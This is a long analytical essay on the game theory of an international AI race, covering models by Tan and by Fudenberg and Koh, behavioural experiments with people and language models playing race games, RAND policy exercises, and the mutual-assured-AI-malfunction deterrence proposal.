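Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single actor that wants above all to survive. But the people who decide whether to race may expect to gain much more from winning than other citizens do, while facing the same disaster if the race goes wrong.

If citizens value winning at 1 and a disaster at −9, the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that they would want to keep an agreement they trusted if the risk of disaster was above 10 percent. A leader who also values disaster at −9 but values winning at 3, because it would bring personal power, has a threshold of 25 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, the citizens would want to keep the agreement, as in a stag hunt, but their leader would want to break it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

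A commenter on the essay gave a more personal example. An older leader who gets superintelligence quickly might live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. A younger person could wait a few decades for safer AI and still benefit.

This objection most weakens Katzke and Futerman's warning about the concentration of power. Citizens have reason to fear that whoever controls the AI will seize power, but someone who expects to control it may see that power as part of the prize. However, a president cannot be sure of keeping control of an AI that a company built, so some leaders have reason to share their citizens' fear.

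Even a leader with no such ambitions may think mainly about the next election. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face one every four years, and that a ruling party's short-term interests may conflict with the country's long-term ones.

### When the two sides disagree about the prize or the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the prize and the danger. If the countries disagree, the more optimistic one can decide the outcome for both. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the threshold is 1.6, one country puts the shared cost of racing at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The second country accelerates whatever its rival does. The first would much prefer that both hold back, but once it knows the other will accelerate, it does better to accelerate too.

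In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is worried enough about losing control might pause anyway. Two equal rivals both race if they rate the harm from losing control at 5 and 1, but if the first rates it at 10 instead, it pauses while the other races.

Disagreement about the prize has the same effect. Suppose both countries put the shared cost at 3, but one thinks the prize is 8 and the other thinks it is 20. Their thresholds are 1.6 and 4, so the second country accelerates and the first follows. One government that believes in a decisive advantage is enough to start a race, even if its rival cares mainly about using AI in the economy.

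Each side may also trust itself more than its rival. Suppose the United States and China each put the risk of disaster at 5 percent if it builds superintelligence itself and 30 percent if the other does, and each thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good. Each then puts its own risk below 10 percent, the level at which the expected harm would equal the expected gain. Each would therefore build even if the other held back, although it thinks the other's project is far too dangerous.

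Two governments can also hold the same views and still race because neither knows that the other agrees. If both put the cost at 3, each will hold back only if it is at least 53 percent confident that the other will too. A government that thinks there is an even chance that its rival sees little danger will therefore accelerate, and its rival may be doing so for the same reason. Public statements about the danger could help, but only if the other side believes them.

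Disagreement is harder to avoid with more developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no realistic chance of winning, but if ten serious developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of underestimating the danger enough to race, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would race.

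One possible response is to help the more cautious side win. Jensen and colleagues tested this idea with a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They count a developer as more cautious if it believes that safety is harder to achieve. Subsidizing a developer's computing power usually made a disaster less likely if that developer was much more cautious than its competitors, but often made one more likely if it was only somewhat more cautious. A developer that still faces close competition may spend much of its extra computing power on performance, which can make its AI harder to keep safe. If the subsidy is large enough, competitors can no longer keep up and the developer can concentrate on safety.

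## Does a greater shared danger slow a race?

In the one-shot models, a large enough shared danger gives two rivals a reason to hold back together. Economists who model races over time disagree about whether this remains true. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI, so they may deploy it even when each expects to end up worse off. Fudenberg and Koh model two competing firms and find that a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. The two analyses differ mainly over what happens when one side holds back.

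### Why the shared loss cancels out

Tan's model concerns the end of the race, when two countries are able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it works safely, which has probability π. The follower gets a share S of that value, and the leader gets the rest but pays a cost I to deploy. If the AGI is unsafe, each country loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

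Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts the second line from the first to decide whether to lead or follow. The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I. The country therefore prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible a disaster would be.

Suppose AGI is worth 20, has an 80 percent chance of being safe and costs 8 to deploy, and the winner takes everything.

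| Loss from a disaster | Leader gets | Follower gets | Gain from leading | Value of AGI at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | −12 | −20 | 8 | 35 |
| **1,000** | −192 | −200 | 8 | 260 |

In both cases, each country would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than 10. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 35 in the first case and 260 in the second. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 in the first case, and from 10 to 260 in the second, the "suicide region".

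Countries deploy above 10 however bad the disaster would be, so a larger D does not make them deploy sooner. The region widens with D only because more of those deployments have a negative expected value.

A greater danger speeds up the race if each country thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. By its own estimate, deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 to the country if a disaster means a loss of 100, and 100 if it means a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this extra incentive to deploy first the "saviour premium", and it is largest for the countries that worry most about a careless rival.

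In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that waits can expect to survive as long as both sides can retaliate. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −(1 − π)D, so D does not cancel out, and the prize needed to make an attack worthwhile rises with the destruction. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, then with the same numbers a country would attack only for a prize above 35 when D is 100, and above 260 when D is 1,000.

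### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make the developer set money aside before deploying AGI, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. This adds a loss to the leader's payoff but not to the follower's, so the loss doesn't cancel out. Each country loses D in a disaster, so the liability has to be 2D to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two countries together. In the example with D at 100, a liability of 200 raises the value at which a country deploys from 10 to 60. A liability of 100 would raise it to 35, which is enough to prevent deployments from which the leader expects to lose.

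Tan accepts that nobody could set aside twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still discourage some deployments. The equations also overstate the amount required, because they assume the developer loses the money only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. A developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it, and in the example a certain loss of 40 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200.

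The second remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize. In the example, the follower's share would have to be about 42 percent if the loss from a disaster is 100 and 49 percent if it is 1,000. The more dangerous AGI is, the closer the split has to be to equal. But a winner that gained lasting power could refuse to share the prize, so Fearon's problem of unenforceable promises applies here too.

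Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that these remedies require an authority that can coerce the racers, and that none exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary body that would help AI developers share computing power and data, charge them a fee and spend it on safety research. Since sharing also speeds up AI development, the scheme works only if the research makes AI safer without making it much more capable.

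### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete with no final prize to win. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two years adds two units. The frontier is the leading firm's capability.

The safety threshold is the highest AI capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the frontier is above this threshold. The hazard is the yearly rate of such disasters during that time, and it may be constant or may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

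A firm earns a profit of exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Each additional unit of A raises the firm's profit by a proportion of roughly α, and each additional unit of B lowers it by roughly β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α − β is 0.04 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year until a disaster happens. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 2 percent a year and there is no danger. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ, the two paths are worth these multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

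Pacing: 1/(r − 0.02)

Racing: 1/(r − 0.04 + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ is above 2 percent a year, whatever the discount rate r. At a discount rate of 5 percent, pacing is worth 33 years of current profit. Racing is worth 50 years of current profit if the hazard is 1 percent, but 25 if it is 3 percent.

This comparison shows which path the firms would choose if they could decide together. Whether either path is an equilibrium depends on what one firm could gain by changing course alone, and for that α matters as well as the difference between α and β. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the results are:

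| Yearly hazard | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 2%** | Yes | No |
| **2% to 5%** | Yes | Yes |
| **Above 5%** | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), equals the break-even hazard because either firm can secure the racing payoff by racing forever, so neither will keep to a pace that brings it less. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. To see why, suppose one firm is ahead, its capability is exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival always races. Each year the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up half a unit of capability, which lowers its later profits by about 5 percent. In return, it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 5 percent a year, the leader does better by slowing down, even though its rival keeps racing.

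If α were 0.06 and β were 0.02, the upper cutoff would fall to 3 percent, while the break-even hazard would still be 2 percent. Between the two, both firms would prefer to pace but can get stuck racing. Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, though Fudenberg and Koh do not show that pacing is then the only equilibrium.

If AI is already far ahead of safety, two evenly matched firms may race because safety would take too long to catch up. With a hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, they pause if safety could catch up within about six years and race otherwise. A greater danger makes them more patient. At a hazard of 10 percent, they would wait up to 16 years, but they would still race if safety needed longer than that.

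### Does holding back lower the risk?

In Tan's model, if one country waits, its rival deploys at once with the same probability of disaster, so the country that waited gives up the prize without becoming any safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down delays the frontier's advance. The firm behind adds no danger until it catches up, and it may then slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh's equations give Tan's result when holding back doesn't lower the risk. Suppose two firms are level and one of them will race whatever happens. If the other slows down, it loses profit without changing the frontier or the hazard, so racing is its best response however high the hazard is. A high hazard makes a difference because a firm left alone in front would want to slow down too, so its rival has no reason to expect it to race forever.

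In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared cost of racing favors restraint if the rival holds back, but it cancels out if the rival accelerates, as it does in Tan's paper. Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries will start racing, while Tan assumes they already are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, assume that the winner's own safety work determines the chance of disaster, so a state that takes more care lowers the risk whenever it wins. In their model, the prospect of a worse disaster makes the race safer or leaves its safety unchanged. They also consider races in which the loser's work affects the risk too, for example because both sides carry out dangerous tests. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. If the states don't know how capable they are and think a rival's victory is as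 bad as a disaster, giving winner and loser equal influence on the risk can halve their safety effort.

Tan's countries would also be safer if both waited, because the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on research. In the example with D at 100, doubling the research time would raise that chance from 80 to 96 percent. The leader would then get 7.2 and the follower −4, instead of −12 and −20. But each country would want to deploy a moment before the other, since that would win the prize with almost no loss of safety. Each could expect the other to think the same way and so plan to deploy even earlier, until little of the wait was left.

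Tan thinks reliable monitoring could stop this for a while. A country that knew its rival was years from being able to deploy could take its time. But as the rival got close, the country that was behind might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing.

Tan's model is therefore better suited to a final step that decides the race, and Fudenberg and Koh's is better suited to the period before it, when companies release one model after another and can see how their rivals respond. A greater danger could slow competition in that earlier period without preventing a rush at the end. That rush might not happen if no single deployment would be decisive.

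### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger and are visible to the other firm. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that broke the agreement has a lead the rival cannot close.

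With the earlier figures, including a discount rate of 5 percent, firms facing a hazard of 2.1 percent can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 13 months. At a hazard of 3 percent, they can sustain it with a lag of almost 12 years, and at hazards above 5 percent, they can sustain it with any lag. A greater danger therefore makes secrecy less harmful, because a secret lead is worth less when a disaster is more likely to end the profits it brings. But joint racing also remains an equilibrium at any hazard, because a firm gains nothing by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless.

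Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track their internal models. Both firms could benefit from revealing their progress, since each would have less to gain by cheating.

Even a great shared danger may not slow a race if rivals cannot see each other stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a second model, in which firms that stop cannot start again. A firm that stops keeps the profits from the technology it has already built, and once both firms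 have stopped there is no further danger.

When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will then prefer stopping to racing on alone. Climate negotiators facing an uncertain threshold cannot respond to each other so quickly. But if the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, the second may respond too late to make stopping first worthwhile. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium.

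The result also depends on trust, meaning how confident each firm is that its rival is rational and not a firm that would never stop. In a version where stopping together would be best from the beginning:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

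Better monitoring does not always help. When trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops immediately. If detection gets faster still, stopping becomes self-enforcing again.

Openness can also lead close rivals to neglect safety while letting distant ones be careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who also study states that choose their safety levels only once, find that the balance between these effects depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In their formula, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and an 88 percent chance when it is 20. In one simulation, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private when decisiveness was below about 6,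 and more dangerous above that level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the United States that the Soviet space program was further ahead than Americans had thought. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite program low priority, and the launch changed his mind. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they differed in many other ways. The missile gap suggests the opposite, because poor information fed the American buildup.

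The two sets of results are compatible. Openness lets states that choose only once learn how close the race is, but they cannot respond to a rival that slows down. It is more useful to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can respond.

### A distant finish

Restraint is also easier if AGI is far off and countries can profit from AI in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race with many rounds. Each round has a fixed chance that one country gets AGI, which ends the game. Otherwise, both countries earn a return from the AI they already have and choose again whether to accelerate. If either country accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

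In the earlier case with a shared cost of 1, a country playing only once would accelerate. Suppose instead that the countries play repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round before then, each country earns 1 if both develop carefully and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country accelerating alone earns 2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development is worth 15 to each country and breaking the agreement is worth about 11. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development is worth 7 and breaking the agreement is worth 7.05, so the agreement narrowly fails.

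A country that expects AGI soon has less to lose by breaking an agreement, because others will have few rounds left to punish it. Belief in a short race can therefore undermine cooperation even if everyone's view of the danger stays the same. The result also depends on joint restraint being better for the racers than joint racing until AGI arrives, which may not be true of AI companies that need new models to attract customers. In this model, accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not how soon it arrives.

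The early history of the atomic bomb fits the idea that rivals are more open when their goal seems far off. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission then. American scientists began to conceal their work as a bomb began to seem achievable.

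Root, also writing for RAND, is less hopeful about repeated play. In Root's models of the United States and China, repetition makes the rivalry worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. In both RAND papers, a greater shared danger can favor cooperation.

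### Would a smaller disaster be a warning?

Tan doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would persuade rivals to slow down, though some people hope it would, as Chernobyl changed attitudes to nuclear power. An AI system might cut power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, for example, and convince everyone that a larger failure would be worse than they had thought. That would raise D, but D cancels out. Tan expects such an accident to help only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

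But an accident could also convince people that AGI is less likely to work safely. This would raise Tan's threshold for deploying, because an unsafe AGI brings no prize. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of safety from 80 to 40 percent would raise the threshold from 10 to 20. A warning that made a disaster seem more likely could therefore slow the race even in Tan's model.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of a warning depends on how much it raises the firms' estimate of the hazard. With the earlier figures, raising that estimate from 1 to 3 percent a year would make pacing possible, but the firms might still go on racing. Raising it to 6 percent would mean that always racing was no longer an equilibrium. Both firms would have to draw the same lesson from the accident, though. If each blamed it on the other's carelessness, the saviour premium would grow and both might speed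 up.

An accident might also lead to better safety methods, but those would not necessarily reduce the total risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. But if the rivalry is only moderately hostile, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

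## How do people and AI models play AI-race games?

The models so far assume that rivals work out which choice serves them best. People may not, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had volunteers play a simple AI race for money. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, 340 finished. Players received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on their choices.

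The players competed in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose at the same moment between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points:

| A player's points per round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

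From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and the companies split the prize if they tied.

Only the winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced a risk of 5, 30 or 45 percent. After each round, players saw both sides' choices, points, progress and risk.

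### When does safety pay?

Two players will tie if both always play safe or both always play unsafe. If both play safe, each can expect half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds, or 59 points. If both play unsafe, each can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Joint safety therefore gives a higher expected score once the maximum risk is above about 13 percent. The table shows a player's expected score when each side sticks to one choice throughout.

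| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum of 10 percent, the game is a deadlock, because both players do better if both are unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, it is a stag hunt. At 60 percent, a player should play safe if the rival is more than 68 percent likely to do the same, while at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13 and 51 percent, and the experiment used no level in that range.

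Players can change their choice each round, so always playing safe is risky. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move gives a half-step lead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that move is worth about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, because one unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always playing safe was never an equilibrium. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the only equilibrium was for both players to use tit for tat.

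The loser avoids the setback, which also affects the incentives. Suppose the maximum is 90 percent and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who does the same ties and expects 6.8 points, while one who plays safe in the first round and unsafe afterward finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. If a developer lost control of AI, however, the loser of the race would suffer too. The game's setback is more like the liability Tan proposed, which only the leader pays.

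### What people did

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict unsafe choices, though the researchers had expected it to.

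The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and its higher rate is hard to interpret because the mix of players was different. About 69 percent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. In an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. In theory, players who learned which strategies gave the highest payoffs would almost always play unsafe at 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent, but real players responded much less to the risk.

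The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move would therefore have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with the leader slightly more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han chose these analyses only after their planned tests had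 failed, so the results need confirming in a new experiment.

The experiment does not contradict Harris and Vickers's model, in which firms far behind in a patent race give up, because players in the experiment lost nothing by staying in the race. A player who was behind and never caught up could keep choosing the faster option, earning more points each round and facing no danger.

### The same race played by AI models

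In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play this game against copies of themselves. Each model played 30 races, and the table compares its choices in the first five rounds with people's.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
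| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk, which these averages do not show. GPT-5-nano played safe most of the time at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is the better choice for the pair in each case. Its fairly low average therefore does not mean it was cautious regardless of the payoffs.

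People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns, all of which appeared in people's games. All of Claude Opus 5's games fitted two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fitted three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

Pham and colleagues varied the models' instructions, describing the executive each model played as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Seven models, including five from the table, played all six versions. They made unsafe choices more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious, by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

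It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not in the table, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the table may have understood the game better, but their choices alone cannot show that they were reasoning about the race.

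### Do AI models cooperate in other dilemmas?

*GT-HarmBench* tests 15 models on 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, each built around a simple game that the model plays once against a copy of itself. In one story, a defense minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

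Overall, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time. They did so in 77 percent of chicken games, where joint defection is a disaster for both sides, but less often in the two games that people most often use to describe the AI race:

| Best joint outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
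| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **Average of 15 models** | 47% | 57% |

A self-interested player should find it easier to cooperate in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash fits that prediction, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the stag hunt. The models seem to have responded to the stories as well as the payoffs. When they were given the prisoner's dilemma payoffs without a story, they defected about 91 percent of the time.

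The researchers also tried five ways to help six of the models cooperate. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side, which raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In chicken, the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. When a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight on. A promise of restraint can lead to exploitation if the other side prefers defecting against a cooperator to cooperating with one.

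### Exercises with policymakers

Policy exercises use more realistic situations and more experienced players, but have fewer controls. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company believed it had already built AGI and wanted government support. According to Girven, also of RAND, the exercise belongs to a series of two-hour simulations for policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, which RAND had by then run 52 times with nine scenarios.

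Participants' recommendations depended on what they thought the winner would gain. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favored more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who stressed the safety risks were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

This is the most direct evidence here that belief in a prize makes people less willing to cooperate, but it does not prove that the belief was the cause. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. The participants also advised only one side and were told in the scenario that the other had already decided to race.

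In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the development of advanced AI, players lead governments and companies. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years, and concluded that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the danger. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies in the game tended to put safety second and governments sometimes took military action when they fell behind.

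The rules of the game and the people running it affect these results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's decision is evidence of how experienced people might act under pressure, but the greater risk of invasion was the moderator's judgment about how China would respond.

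### Can small games tell us about governments?

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but kept the prize at 100 points, so their experiment does not test whether a larger prize makes people race harder. They cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took more risks when the winner got a larger share of the reward. A version of the AI race that gave the winner 60 points and the runner-up 40 would test this directly.

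The experiment also does not test a shared disaster. The climate experiment by Milinski and colleagues did, but its players could not win anything from one another. An experiment closer to the race to AGI would combine a prize for the winner with a setback that could wipe out both players' earnings.

A player in the race could lose only about £2.40, while a government could lose a war or its independence. Higher stakes might make a government more careful, or more afraid of letting a rival get ahead, so the 56 percent rate of unsafe choices can't be used to estimate how often governments would cut corners. Governments also have advisers, can negotiate, and must answer to voters or party officials.

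The way players responded to their rivals is more likely to apply to governments, because it resembles the tit for tat that people often use in repeated games. The experiment also suggests that monitoring alone may not keep a race safe. Players chose unsafe development more often than not, even though they could see every move their rivals made, which no intelligence agency can expect to do. But they could not negotiate an agreement before the race began, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well monitoring would work alongside one.

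The results for AI models could matter more directly if officials ask such models for advice. In the story about autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast would have given a minister opposite recommendations. The wording of the question could matter as much as the choice of model, since adding explicit payoffs to the stories made several models less cooperative.

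## Could threats of retaliation restrain AI development as they restrained nuclear use?

The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other to avoid a nuclear war, because each knew that the other could retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using threats in a similar way to stop any state from gaining a decisive lead in AI, and calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

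A state that thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence has a reason to disable the project first. If the rival controls the superintelligence, the state may lose its independence, and if nobody controls it, everyone is in danger. If all the leading states can disable one another's projects, and know it, none of them has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The possible responses range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They expect states to threaten them anyway and want to make the result more stable.

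In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They describe MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. They also accept that it works differently from nuclear deterrence.

| What deterrence needs | Against a nuclear attack | Against an AI project |
|---|---|---|
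| **Detection** | Satellites and radar can spot a missile launch, and nobody can miss a nuclear explosion | Outsiders can see a large data center but not what it is doing |
| **A line that triggers action** | A nuclear attack | AI that designs its successors without human help, or some earlier warning sign |
| **The means to act** | Enough surviving weapons to destroy the attacker's cities | Sabotage that stops the project in time |
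| **Accepting the risk of escalation** | The war has already begun | The sabotage itself may start a war |

A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until the other side attacks, but a state relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to act before its rival succeeds, even though it may not know how close the rival is.

### Detecting a dangerous project

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that a few companies make the specialized chips for advanced AI and that large data centers are easy to see. But a country can run a data center abroad, and the same chips can do many kinds of work. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the chips it has. Participants in the RAND exercise described by Predd and colleagues wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether a new AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

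Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if few projects were dangerous. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 projects are close to superintelligence, and spies flag 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so only 32 percent of alarms would be correct. The state in an earlier example had reason to attack once it put the chance of domination above 20 percent, so it would attack after every alarm, and about two thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

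Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that a sudden jump in capability could take rivals by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that rivals would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, but a doctrine can also make attacks more acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more tolerant of sabotage, and they think this should happen.

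### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the main line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research on better AI entirely by itself. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. But a company could move from one to the other gradually, with people checking a little less of the work each month.

David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short online forum post, argues that people will probably recognize the decisive moment only in hindsight. If so, states have a reason to act early because they do not know where the danger begins.

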